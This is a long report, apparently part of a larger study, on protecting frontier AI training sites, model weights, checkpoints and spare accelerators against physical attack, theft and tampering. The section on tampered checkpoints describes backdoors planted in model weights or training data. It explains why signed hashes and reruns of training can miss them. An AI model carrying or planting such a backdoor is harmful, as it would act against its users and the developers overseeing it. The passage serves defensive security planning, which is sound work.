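Church and Scaparra give a small example in which four sites serve four places, and each place uses the nearest surviving site. The owner protects two sites and the attacker destroys the other two. Losing the most important pair would add 10 units of travel. If the owner protects that pair, losing the other two adds 9, but if the owner protects one site from each pair, the attack adds only 4.

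They also prove that the best plan must protect at least one of the parts that the worst attack on the unprotected system would destroy, since otherwise the attacker could carry out that attack unchanged. This gives a quick test for any plan. In the invented example, the worst two-part attack destroys the transformers and the weights, so a plan that protects only the halls and accelerators would still leave the developer waiting 30 months.

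Some protections help much more together than separately. In a test with 15 sites and an attacker who could destroy four, Church and Scaparra found that protecting a second site helped nearly three times as much as protecting the first. The same could happen at a cluster if transformers and accelerators both took 24 months to replace. If the weights were safe, protecting either part alone would not shorten recovery, but protecting both would shorten it by 14 months.

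Protected parts also have to work together after the attack. In one oil storage and pipeline network Brown and colleagues studied, losing two parts stopped all output. With a connected backbone of protected parts, an attacker would have to destroy at least seven others to cut output below half. At an AI site, a protected transformer would stand idle until crews replaced any switchgear or cable it needed.

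For reasons like these, *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2015) defines resilience by how well a whole system operates after losing components. *Operational Energy Vulnerability and Resilience* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2024) labels starting from a list of assets "not recommended". A list is still useful as an inventory, and it may give the right answer at a site with little backup equipment. But the planner needs to check it against combinations of losses.

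### Whether to show or hide the defences

A developer has some control over what an attacker can see. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) concludes that a defender does better to make its choices public. Bier (2005), a paper with the same title, explains the model in plain language. The defender spends money to lower the chance that an attack on each asset will succeed. The attacker sees the resulting chances, multiplies each by how much it values the asset, and picks the asset with the highest product. The defender does not know how much the attacker values each asset.

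In this model, a defender that reveals its defences can do at least as well as one that hides them, because it can still choose the same defences. It can often do better by steering the attacker towards a less damaging target. In the invented example, an attacker with a single strike might see the protection around the transformers and hit the halls instead, which would set the developer back 10 months rather than 24.

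Steering an attacker can also leave the developer worse off. Bier points out that an asset can be "too secure". Suppose an attacker cares equally about destroying the halls and the transformers, and an attack has a 60% chance of success on the halls and 50% on the transformers. The attacker chooses the halls, and the expected delay is 60% of 10 months, or 6 months. If the developer pays to harden the halls until the chance falls to 40%, the attacker switches to the transformers, and the expected delay rises to 50% of 24 months, or 12 months.

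Extra protection never increases the worst-case harm in the defender-attacker-defender model, where both sides measure harm in the same way. That model would fit a rival that only wants to delay a project quite well, but Bier's model would better fit an attacker who wants a dramatic fire for propaganda.

An electricity company may own the substation while the developer owns the halls. Bier finds that separate defenders tend to spend too much in total, since each gains by diverting attacks to the other. One plan for the whole site would avoid this. Her results also suggest leaving parts unprotected when there are many similar ones. Building a shelter for each of a site's roughly 500 distribution transformers would make little sense, since an attacker would be unlikely to choose any particular one.

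Secrecy works better when the attacker has to guess. Bier gives the example of air marshals, who can't be split between planes, so it helps to hide which planes have one. A developer with one spare transformer and several places to store it is in a similar position. Brown and colleagues estimated the chance of detecting someone crossing a stretch of the US border. Visible patrols, checkpoints and sensors raised it from 4% to at most 11%, while a hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%. They trust the comparison more than the exact percentages, and they expect people would eventually learn where the hidden measures were.

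Extra protection at a weak site reduces the loss from an attack there, but it may also reveal where to strike. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studies this tradeoff when only the defender knows which sites are weak. Powell finds that secrecy usually matters more than reducing the loss if an extra dollar does no more good at a weak site than at a strong one. The defender should then divide its resources the same way whether or not a site is weak. If weak sites are easier to improve, protecting them may be worth the risk of revealing them.

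Bier and colleagues give different advice from Powell because they assume the defender is unsure what the attacker wants, while Powell assumes the attacker is unsure how weak the sites are. An AI developer faces both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can hide a large substation, so the developer might as well make the substation's protection obvious. An attacker is less likely to know how many spares the developer has, where it keeps them or where the copies of the weights are. The developer could announce that these reserves exist without revealing their locations.

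### Where the estimates can go wrong

The most dangerous assumption is probably that protected parts cannot fail, because a vault that survives one strike may not survive five. Hausken, in an article also called *Choosing what to protect*, criticises Bier and colleagues for leaving out how much effort the attacker puts into each target. In Hausken's model, an attack's chance of success depends on what both sides spend. A planner can allow for this by rerunning the calculation with each protected part destroyed in turn. In the invented example, the delay rises from 10 months to 16 if the vault fails, and to 24 if the transformer protection fails.

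Fixed repair times also make the result look better than it is. Suppose the transformers and weights are safe, the halls take either 8 or 12 months, and the accelerators take either 5 or 11, with each outcome equally likely and independent of the others. The averages are still 10 and 8 months, but the developer must wait for both, which takes 10.75 months on average. In one case out of four, the accelerators arrive after the halls are ready. A reserve of accelerators would therefore save about three weeks on average, although the calculation with fixed times showed no benefit from it.

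An attacker may also watch the repairs and wait to strike again. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* studies a project whose tasks have random durations, including a version in which the attacker adapts to new information during the work. If an attacker destroyed the halls again in the ninth month of a ten-month rebuild, the developer would finish after 19 months at the earliest. The attacker's best time for a second strike may be shortly before the longest job is complete.

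The example treats the five parts as separate targets, but a fire in a hall would probably also ruin the accelerators inside. A planner should therefore list all the damage each plausible attack would cause, rather than count each part as a separate loss. Some measures also protect several parts at once. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) covers spending on intelligence and border defence, which can protect every site if it succeeds. Air defence and extra repair crews could similarly protect several parts of a cluster.

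The calculation should also include accidents. Powell considers threats that can arise from an attack or by chance, and *Efficient Solution Methods for a General r-Interdiction Median Problem with Fortification* combines random failures and deliberate attacks in one model. A spare transformer would shorten the outage after an ordinary breakdown, but a blast wall would not help with a fault inside the transformer. If the two cost about the same and save equal time after an attack, the spare is the better purchase.

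## Protecting model weights and checkpoints

The vault in the invented example saves six months only if it holds everything the run needs, in a form the developer can still read.

### What a run needs in order to resume

Weights are enough to use a finished model, but not to resume a training run. The optimizer keeps running averages for every weight, and a run that restarts without them may lose some of its progress. The developer also needs the training data and the order in which the run was reading it, or the run will repeat some documents and skip others. The data can take up more space than the checkpoint. Forty trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at four bytes each would fill 160 terabytes (TB). But the data seldom changes, so a backup may stay current for months.

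Code and configuration files are small and easy to undervalue. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a 102-billion-parameter model on 504 accelerators, where correcting one mismatched number format made training 13.7% faster. A team that saved its weights but lost hundreds of such fixes would have to find them again. Some of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. RAND, an American research institute, points out that a developer can gather weights in one secure place, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and staff.

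Late in training, many developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software scores the results. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), on the Ling 2.0 family of models, describes a scoring system that handles 40,000 requests at once and runs the model's code in isolated test environments, some of which imitate databases, web browsers and software projects. Without a copy of these environments, this stage of training could not continue even if every weight survived.

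The last item is the decryption key, because a developer that encrypts its backups and loses the key has lost the backups too.

### How large the copies are

The parameters, or weights, of a two-trillion-parameter model take up 4 TB at two bytes each. A common training method also keeps a more precise four-byte copy of each weight and two four-byte optimizer averages, bringing the total to 14 bytes per parameter, or 28 TB. Lablup measured its checkpoints at 1,295 gigabytes (GB), or about 12.7 bytes per parameter, which supports this estimate.

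| What the developer copies | Bytes per parameter | Size | Time at 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2 | 4 TB | About 5 minutes |
| Full training state | 14 | 28 TB | About 37 minutes |

These times assume that the link runs at its full speed of 12.5 GB per second, but real systems often run much slower. When Lablup's cluster reloaded its checkpoints and data, it used on average only 21.5% of the storage system's maximum read speed, partly because requests had to queue. At a fifth of its rated speed, the link in the table would take about three hours to transfer the full state.

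### How much work an attack destroys

The work lost equals the age of the newest surviving copy. Its age is measured from when the system captured the state, so a copy that took 37 minutes to send is already 37 minutes old when it arrives. If the developer sends full copies one after another over the same link, the newest complete copy at the far end is always between 37 and 75 minutes old.

For ordinary breakdowns, engineers often choose how often to save with the Young-Daly formula:

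T = √(2δM)

Here T is the time between checkpoints, δ is how long each save interrupts training, and M is the average time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction δ/T of the training time. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which wastes a further fraction T/(2M). The formula gives the value of T that minimizes the sum of these two fractions.

In the main phase of Lablup's run, saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds and the run failed about every 56 hours, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. The team saved every 134 minutes, and saves and lost work together took up 2.2% of the training time. In a later phase it saved every 82 minutes, and that share fell to 1.82%, close to the minimum possible in that phase, 1.72%.

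The formula helps little against an attack. *GoCkpt* (2025) explains that the average loss of half an interval depends on failures occurring at random and at a steady rate. An attacker chooses the time, and nobody can estimate M for an event that has never happened at the site. More importantly, the formula only works if the checkpoints survive. A developer could save every 45 minutes and still lose months of work if a fire destroyed the hall where all the checkpoints were stored.

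Newer recovery systems do not solve this problem. *Leto* (2026) describes one that resumes training on the surviving hardware without loading a checkpoint, but it still keeps checkpoints for fatal failures. *Checkmate* (2025) presents a method that saves the model after every training step, with almost no slowdown, by copying the gradients (the corrections each step applies to the weights) as they cross the network. For a two-trillion-parameter model, one step's gradients would fill about 4 TB at two bytes each. Sending them to a distant site at 100 gigabits per second would take about five minutes, far longer than a typical step. Frequent saves are becoming practical inside the cluster, but that is where an attack is most likely to destroy them.

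How often the developer should send a copy away therefore depends on how much work it is willing to repeat. If it sends one a day, it will lose about half a day's work on average, plus the time the copy takes to arrive. Hourly copies would save most of that half day, but half a day is trivial compared with a ten-month wait for new halls. Repeating the work would take longer on a smaller cluster, since a tenth of the accelerators would need ten days to repeat one day's work.

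### An on-site vault, distant copies and offline copies

| | Main cost | Age of newest copy | Time to get it back | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened vault on site | Construction | About an hour or less | Under an hour, or weeks if rubble blocks the entrance | The attack on the halls may also destroy it |
| Distant copy on a network | A fast link and a second secure site | One to several hours | Hours | Intruders can steal or delete it remotely |
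| Offline copy on stored drives | Couriers and guards | A day to a week | About a day | It goes out of date, and someone could steal it on the road |

The drives cost almost nothing by the standards of a gigawatt site. Nearly all the money goes to protecting them, and an on-site vault is the hardest to protect because it is next to the target.

An on-site vault therefore adds little once the developer has good distant copies. It would allow faster restoration, but after a major attack the developer will wait months for halls or power, which is enough time to bring the data from anywhere. If only one hall burns, ordinary storage in another hall may be enough. The vault might hold a copy a few hours newer than the distant one, but saving those hours of training would seldom justify building a bunker.

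The argument depends on how good the distant copies are. Copies in several buildings of one region are not distant enough, as Amazon's customers in Bahrain found. One stolen administrator password might also be enough to delete every copy connected to the same network, however far apart they are. An offline copy protects against that. One distant copy on the network and one offline copy in another region would protect against more kinds of attack than a vault beside the halls, and would probably cost less.

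A vault's remaining use is to protect things that cannot leave the site or that the developer will not let leave. The weights may well be in the second group.

### Each copy is another chance of theft

Someone who steals the weights gets the result of training without paying for it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, notes that weights are hard to smuggle out because they fill terabytes, but easy for a thief to use.

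To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each copy of the weights has a 10% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen over some period, independently of the others. Keeping two copies instead of one cuts the chance of losing everything from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance that at least one is stolen from 1% to about 2%. A third copy cuts the chance of total loss to 0.1% and raises the chance of theft to about 3%. If theft and total loss were equally harmful, two copies would be best, with three almost as good. A single copy would be better only if theft were more than about nine times as harmful as total loss.

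Some developers might consider theft worse than losing every copy, because they could retrain a lost model in months, while a rival would keep a stolen one permanently. The copies are also unlikely to be independent, since one corrupt employee might have access to all of them.

Backups also interfere with one of the simplest defences against theft, a limit on how much data can leave the building. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. At 10 GB a day, 4 TB of weights would take 400 days to get out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that compression can shorten that time, but it still recommends strict upload limits. Under the same limit, a single backup of the full training state would take more than seven years. An intruder who gained control of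 a link fast enough for backups could take the weights in five minutes.

### Security Level 5

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) introduced five security levels for AI developers. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable cyber powers. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the leading companies are roughly at SL3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a determined state.

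*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, sets out what the top security level would require. It is designed for an opponent comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Any system that handles the weights directly would sit in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside a single building. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave the enclave, and no network could connect one enclave to another. Data too large to transfer within that limit would have to travel on encrypted drives.

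These rules would forbid the distant network copy in the table above, but they would allow enclaves at several sites and couriers between them. A van that carries 28 TB on a six-hour journey moves data at an average of about 10 gigabits per second. If a van left every day, the newest distant copy would be between 6 and 30 hours old, plus the time to fill and read the drives. Restoring from that copy would lose only about a day's work, and there would be no fast link through which to steal the weights. The rules would cause much more difficulty for training that spans several sites, because the accelerators have to exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues list that as an open question.

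These rules make a vault inside the enclave's building more attractive, because it could hold a copy from the last hour when the van's copy is a day old, but even then the vault saves only about a day.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies SL5 to buildings that run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. It connects parts through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND considers the technology ready to build with, but the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

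Such a building would be a poor place to train a model, since training code changes all the time. A backup vault could still use the diode. Checkpoints would flow in all day, and no data could leave over the network. To restore a checkpoint, authorised staff would have to enter the vault and carry the drives out. However, the design is meant to keep models secret and unaltered, so the building would not necessarily withstand a bomb.

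### Splitting the key

A thief who takes an encrypted drive gets nothing useful from it without the key. Encryption therefore lets the developer more safely keep extra copies of the weights, but the developer must also keep the key, a short string of digits, both safe and secret.

The key also has to exist somewhere outside the cluster. Under the draft SL5 standard, accelerators store keys in secure components that the rest of the computer cannot read. If the only key to a checkpoint were inside accelerators that burned, every copy of that checkpoint would be unreadable. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) raises the related idea of storing weights in a tamper-resistant hardware module. Many such modules erase their keys when they sense a break-in, and an explosion could trigger the same response.

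The usual solution is to split the key into n shares, kept by different people or in different places, so that any k shares restore the key and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For k = 2, it uses a straight line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key. Each share is a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but a single share is consistent with every possible key because a line can be drawn from that point to any height on the axis.

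In a small example, numbers wrap around at 11 as a clock's do at 12. If the key is 7 and the slope is 3, then f(x) = 7 + 3x. The first holder gets f(1) = 10, and the second gets f(2) = 13, which wraps to 2. Together they find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which wraps to 3, and subtract it from the first share, which gives 10 − 3 = 7. For k larger than 2, the line becomes a curve that takes k points to determine. A real key has dozens of digits, so nobody could guess it.

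The table again gives each copy or share an invented 10% risk of destruction and 1% risk of theft.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 10% | 1% |
| Five full copies | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| Five shares, any three restore the key | 0.9% | 0.001% |

Splitting the key protects against both loss and theft better than keeping a single copy. Compared with keeping five full copies, it protects somewhat less well against loss but far better against theft. A developer more worried about loss could let any two of the five shares restore the key.

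The figures hold only if the shares are separate. Three holders who work on the same campus could die in the same attack, and keeping three shares in the same company safe gives little protection against a burglar. Gathering the holders might take a day or two after an attack, which hardly matters if the halls will take months to restore. Thiergart and colleagues recommend requiring two people to approve any sensitive operation on weights, and suggest split keys as one way to enforce this.

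### Faithful copies of a tampered checkpoint

A backup system copies whatever it receives, so if an intruder alters the weights before the backup, the vault will preserve the altered version. The change might be damage that shows up at once, or it might be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes backdoors as hard to find and even harder to remove.

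The standard check for tampering is a hash, a short number calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a system that signs a list of hashes for every part of a checkpoint and does not load anything that fails to match. In a test, it rejected a tampered checkpoint and identified exactly the six components the attack had changed. But it cannot detect malicious weights that the developer signed, because the signed hashes were calculated from the malicious files. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also warns that a matching hash does not show whether a model behaves well.

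Hashing 28 TB would also take a single process almost four hours at 2 GB per second. The developer can divide the work among many machines, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on the accelerators.

The best protection against tampering is to keep older copies, so that the developer can go back to one made before it happened. Gekker and colleagues include a return to known-safe checkpoints among the responses that AI companies should prepare. The developer then loses the work done since the newest clean copy was made. If it notices the tampering after three weeks but keeps only the last seven daily copies, it has no clean copy. Thirty daily copies and twelve monthly ones would take up about 1,200 TB. Lablup's much smaller cluster added about 510 TB to its storage in 55 days, so a frontier developer could easily store this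 much.

Finding out which copies are clean is harder. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* describes defences that compare a suspect model with a trusted copy, but they work best when the two should be nearly identical, and weeks of legitimate training change almost every weight. A developer could instead rerun a short stretch of training from an older checkpoint and check whether the result matches the newer one, apart from small rounding differences. This would reveal direct edits to the weights but not poisoned training data, because rerunning the training would reproduce the backdoor.

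Keeping a history of clean checkpoints takes up storage and creates more files worth stealing. Old checkpoints are less valuable than new ones, but one from last month may be almost as good as today's, so the old ones need the same encryption, ideally with different keys.

### Running the surviving weights on a few racks

A developer that loses its data halls but keeps its weights can still use the model, though it can't train at the old scale. Each accelerator in Lablup's cluster has 192 GB of memory, so 21 of them could hold 4 TB of weights. The model also needs memory for each request it is working on. A single rack of 72 of these chips would have about 13.8 TB, enough for two copies of the weights with about 5.8 TB left over.

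Training needs far more chips than inference, mainly because it takes far more calculation. Its memory needs are modest by comparison, since the 28 TB training state would fit on 146 accelerators. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token the model reads, while inference takes about two for every token it reads or writes. A training run over 40 trillion tokens therefore needs as much calculation as processing 120 trillion tokens for users, and the developer wants it finished within months. If 400,000 accelerators need three months for a run, one rack of 72 would need about 1,400 years, even if it lost no efficiency. The same rack can answer one user in seconds, because an answer needs only a few thousand tokens.

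One rack has less than 0.02% of the lost site's capacity, so it cannot serve the public, but it could still be very valuable to the developer. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of the value of the most advanced models to come from research inside the company than from customers. A few hundred racks rented in other companies' halls might keep the most important part of that research going while builders replaced the site.

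To do this quickly, the developer would need a ready-to-run copy at a distant site, not just a sealed backup. The site would need the serving software installed and the key at hand, and a restore drill would show whether the arrangement worked. Such a copy is more exposed to theft than an encrypted drive, and a thief could also run the model on a single rack. The kind of secure inference data center RAND proposes would suit the standby copy, because the model would already be finished and its software would rarely need to change.

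## Keeping spare accelerators

A standby copy of the weights is useful only if the developer still has accelerators to run it on. Large clusters already keep some spare accelerators for ordinary breakdowns, but these are in the same halls as the working ones, so an attack would probably destroy them too. A reserve against attack has to be much larger and kept somewhere else.

### Spares for everyday failures

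In a conventional training run, one failed accelerator stops all the others. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators in 2024 (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job with about 32,000 accelerators. That job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about one every two and a half hours if each server holds eight accelerators. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, and the most common cause was the memory built into the accelerators.

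Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Restarting takes up to ten minutes, so failures at that rate could leave as little as 44% of the time for useful work. *SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of accelerators. Scaling up from a smaller cluster on that basis would give about 50 minutes between failures at 100,000 accelerators, so such estimates may be too optimistic.

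Spare servers shorten the restart if they are already switched on and connected. Meta found that without such spares, looking for a replacement could take up to five minutes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes how ByteDance sizes its pool of standby machines. The company estimates each machine's daily chance of failure from past records, then uses the binomial distribution to work out how many are likely to fail at the same time.

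The same method gives a rough figure for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers. At Meta's rate for the smaller job, about 22 servers a day would have hardware failures. If each repair took five days, about 112 servers would be out of service at any time. Around 145 spare servers, a little over 1% of the cluster, would be enough nearly every day. If failures came every 18 minutes, the cluster would need about 3%. Meta's rate is 5.4% of servers a month, slightly above the 2 to 5% that IBM reported for its own clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026).

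Small clusters need proportionally more spares because a few failures at once disable a larger share of the cluster. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 60 servers with four in reserve, or almost 7%.

Better software and maintenance can reduce the number of spares needed. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) compares ways to keep a large job going when some accelerators fail, assuming repairs take five days. The simplest method sets aside a whole group of accelerators when one breaks, and it needed 90 spare racks. A method that keeps using the group's working accelerators needed 16, and a refined version needed none. Meta's new system also lets the rest of the cluster continue while one group restarts, which raises useful time from 44% to 80%. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that fixing recurring faults cut the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. It also describes excluding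 machines that have failed before, even after repair, because they tend to fail again.

All these numbers depend on the assumption that machines fail independently. ByteDance calls simultaneous failures of several machines extremely rare, which is reasonable for failures caused by worn-out memory, but a fire can disable several machines at once.

### How much a reserve can restore

If an attack destroyed every hall of a 100,000-accelerator cluster, a developer with another 5,000 accelerators in a distant warehouse could restore 5% of the lost capacity once it found a building with enough power and cooling. A training run that needed 90 days on the full cluster would then take 90 ÷ 0.05 = 1,800 days, or almost five years.

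This assumes that a cluster one twentieth the size takes exactly twenty times as long. A small cluster might do slightly better because it stops less often. If it did useful work 97% of the time instead of 80%, the run would take about 1,500 days, which is still far too long.

The developer would have to store half a cluster to restore half the capacity. Based on purchase orders from August 2026, Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts the price of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a current 72-accelerator rack, at about $5 million, not including the cost of connecting it to a network.

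| Accelerators in reserve | Capacity restored | Length of a 90-day run | Racks to store | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 1,800 days | 70 | $350 million |
| 20,000 | 20% | 450 days | 278 | $1.4 billion |
| 50,000 | 50% | 180 days | 695 | $3.5 billion |

A reserve is most useful when an attack ruins the racks in one hall but leaves the hall repairable. A rack draws about 140 kilowatts, according to Wing VC. Each of the five halls in the 48 MW building described earlier could therefore hold about 70 racks, so a reserve of 5,000 accelerators could refill one hall. If crews can clean the hall and restore its power and cooling in two months, but new racks take six months to arrive, the reserve saves four months. If builders have to replace the hall, the reserve saves time only when another room is available.

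The reserve does not help after an attack on the power equipment alone, because the accelerators in the halls still work. If an attack destroys all the halls, 70 racks in a borrowed building with about 10 MW could support urgent research and some customers, but not the next large training run. If the attacker strikes again after the first repair, the reserve could replace the racks destroyed. The developer would risk losing the replacements in the same way, so it might hold some racks back until the danger had passed.

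### What a stored accelerator needs before it works

An accelerator is of little use outside the rack it was designed for. NVIDIA sells the GB300 as a single liquid-cooled system that combines the accelerators with 36 CPUs. Tom's Hardware reports that each rack has 40 terabytes of memory and each accelerator can draw up to 1,400 watts.

A developer could save money by storing bare accelerators, but it would then have to find all the other parts after the attack. Liu (2026), in *AI server VRM shifts drive power shortages and stretch lead times*, reports waits of more than six months for the small components that regulate voltage inside AI servers. The wait for a complete new rack is just as long, so storing bare accelerators might save no time.

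Complete racks also need a suitable hall. According to the hardware vendor RDP, a GB300 rack weighs about 1.36 tonnes and needs a 480-volt supply and a coolant unit that can remove 150 to 200 kilowatts of heat. An ordinary office building or an air-cooled data center would need major work to house one. Future AI halls may not suit these racks either, because Nvidia plans to move to 800-volt direct current. *Questions emerge over timing of Nvidia's 800V data center push* (Huang, 2026) describes speculation that large-scale deployment could slip beyond 2028. A delay would keep stored racks compatible with new halls for longer.

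Storing racks takes some work. Crews have to drain the coolant, keep the warehouse dry, and update the firmware, the built-in software that controls each component. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that stopped drives from writing any more data, and a rack stored with such a bug would still have it when it came out. Regular tests of a few racks would catch some of these problems, but a full test needs a liquid-cooled room with the right power supply.

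The warehouse also needs guards, because thieves might threaten the reserve as much as a hostile state would. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators normally costs about $400,000 in the United States but more than $1.1 million on the Chinese black market, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in 鉅亨網's *#B300 新聞*.

### Prices, delivery times and the memory shortage

*Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, puts the wait for new orders at 14 to 26 weeks for GB300 racks and 26 to 40 weeks for the B300, which is sold in smaller servers. Customers who ordered during the past two quarters should mostly expect delivery in the second or third quarter of 2027. Existing orders are largely on schedule, so the delay affects new orders, including any a developer would place after an attack.

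Prices vary with the configuration and the seller. Tom's Hardware cites a source who puts a GB300 rack at $6 million to $6.5 million, somewhat above the purchase orders that Wing VC saw. The same source puts the GB300's successor, Vera Rubin, at $5 million to $7 million, though some quotes reach $8.8 million. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* forecasts that Vera Rubin will cost roughly twice as much as the GB300. Some of the lower quotes may be manufacturers' prices without a proper warranty.

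Memory is one reason for the high prices. TweakTown's *NVIDIA is reportedly hiking AI server prices by more than 15%* (2026) links an increase due in early 2027 to rising memory costs. Han (2026) reports in *Nvidia's AI ramp deepens memory squeeze as cloud providers lock up supply* that suppliers expect the memory shortage to worsen through 2027 and into 2028. Large cloud companies are securing memory years ahead, which leaves less for extra orders. A developer that suddenly needed 50,000 accelerators would also need about 28,000 terabytes of memory, and other buyers might already have reserved much of it.

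The shortage strengthens the case for a reserve but also makes one more expensive. Even so, a 26-week wait is shorter than the ten months it takes to build a hall in the hypothetical example.

### What it costs to leave accelerators idle

Spare accelerators earn nothing while they sit in a warehouse. In early December 2026, a B200, a slightly older Nvidia accelerator, rented for $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). At $8.92 an hour, 5,000 accelerators in constant use would bring in about $390 million a year before running costs, so leaving the reserve idle for a year could cost about as much as buying it. A long contract would probably bring in less than this short-term price, but the loss would still be large.

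The loss can also be measured in computing. An accelerator stored for two years that then starts work four months before a replacement could have arrived loses 24 months of work to gain four. Even if a developer knew an attack was coming, it would do better to use the accelerator elsewhere until then, unless computing was at least six times as valuable during the emergency. That is possible for the first few racks, since a developer with no computing left needs them badly, but it becomes less plausible with each added rack.

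Stored accelerators also fall behind newer ones. If a developer doubled its capacity every seven months, in line with the largest sites, a reserve equal to 5% of the cluster's capacity would equal 1.5% a year later and less than 0.5% after two years. The developer would have to keep adding to the reserve to keep it at 5%.

The resale value may fall too. TrendForce expects Vera Rubin to account for most of Nvidia's shipments of these large racks in 2027. Suppose, as an invented example, that the new rack did three times the work for twice the price. A stored $5 million rack would then be worth at most about $3.3 million, and the reserve of 70 racks would lose about $117 million. The planner should not add this loss to the lost rent, because accelerators that are rented out lose resale value too.

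Older accelerators have recently held their value better than this suggests. The B200's rent rose 40% in three months because demand exceeded supply. But prices can reverse quickly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late November. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) points out that rents and the prices of AI output moved in opposite directions during the year. Customers may not keep paying higher rents if they earn less from what the accelerators produce.

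Rotation would prevent a reserve from becoming obsolete. Each new delivery would go to the warehouse first, and the oldest racks there would move to the halls. The same number of accelerators would always be idle, but none would stay idle for long. A developer whose accelerators arrive before its halls are ready has the even cheaper option of storing them away from the site, which adds little cost because they would be idle anyway.

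### Recalled accelerators, outside contracts and priority orders

| Option | Cost before an attack | Likely wait after an attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored racks | Purchase price and lost use | Weeks, once a hall is ready | They age without doing any work |
| Own accelerators used for inference elsewhere | Little | Hours to weeks | Customers lose service, and the sites may be too small for training |
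| Contract for outside capacity | A retainer | Days to months | Large connected clusters are scarce |
| Priority order | A deposit | Weeks to months | The racks still need a hall |

The waits in the table are rough judgements. Recalling accelerators from inference is attractive because they earn money until the attack and already have power, cooling and up-to-date software. A developer with as many accelerators for inference as for training could restore 50% of its training capacity by recalling half of its inference accelerators. The 90-day run would then take 180 days if the recalled machines worked together perfectly.

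They probably couldn't. In Meta's network, a message between two buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Salpekar and colleagues therefore keep each group of several thousand accelerators in one building and let the groups exchange only their combined results. An inference site with a few hundred accelerators would be too small to hold such a group, so a developer that wants this option should put its inference in a few large, well-connected sites.

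If some training halls survive, a swap is easier because the developer can rent outside machines for inference and use its remaining halls only for training. SpaceX wants to do this even without an attack. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that Elon Musk is looking for outside capacity to run Grok, so that all the capacity SpaceX has not rented out at its Colossus 2 site can go to training. Musk will consider only accelerators that are already running and insists on good physical security.

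Few accelerators were available to rent for most of 2026, because buyers had tied up almost all new capacity in contracts of up to five years, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis (summarised by 凤凰网). The market loosened in November, when rents for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10%. Buyers could arrange to rent 20,000 GB300s from February 2027, enough to restore a fifth of the cluster in the example. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic was returning rented accelerators and that SpaceX had cut its rents by more than a quarter.

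Musk says that rents are falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 accelerators without fast networks, and that they are still rising sharply for large, well-connected clusters, so the looser market would help mainly with inference.

Renting accelerators after an attack has a much lower expected cost than storing spares before one. At $8.92 an hour, 5,000 accelerators would cost about $330 million for ten months. If the chance of an attack were 5% a year, an invented figure, the expected cost would be about $16 million a year, compared with hundreds of millions for an idle reserve. Renting would still have the lower expected cost if the attack tripled rents. But there may be no capacity to rent, so the developer should sign a contract in advance that lets it displace other customers. The contract should also specify the network and whether the provider may refuse in wartime.

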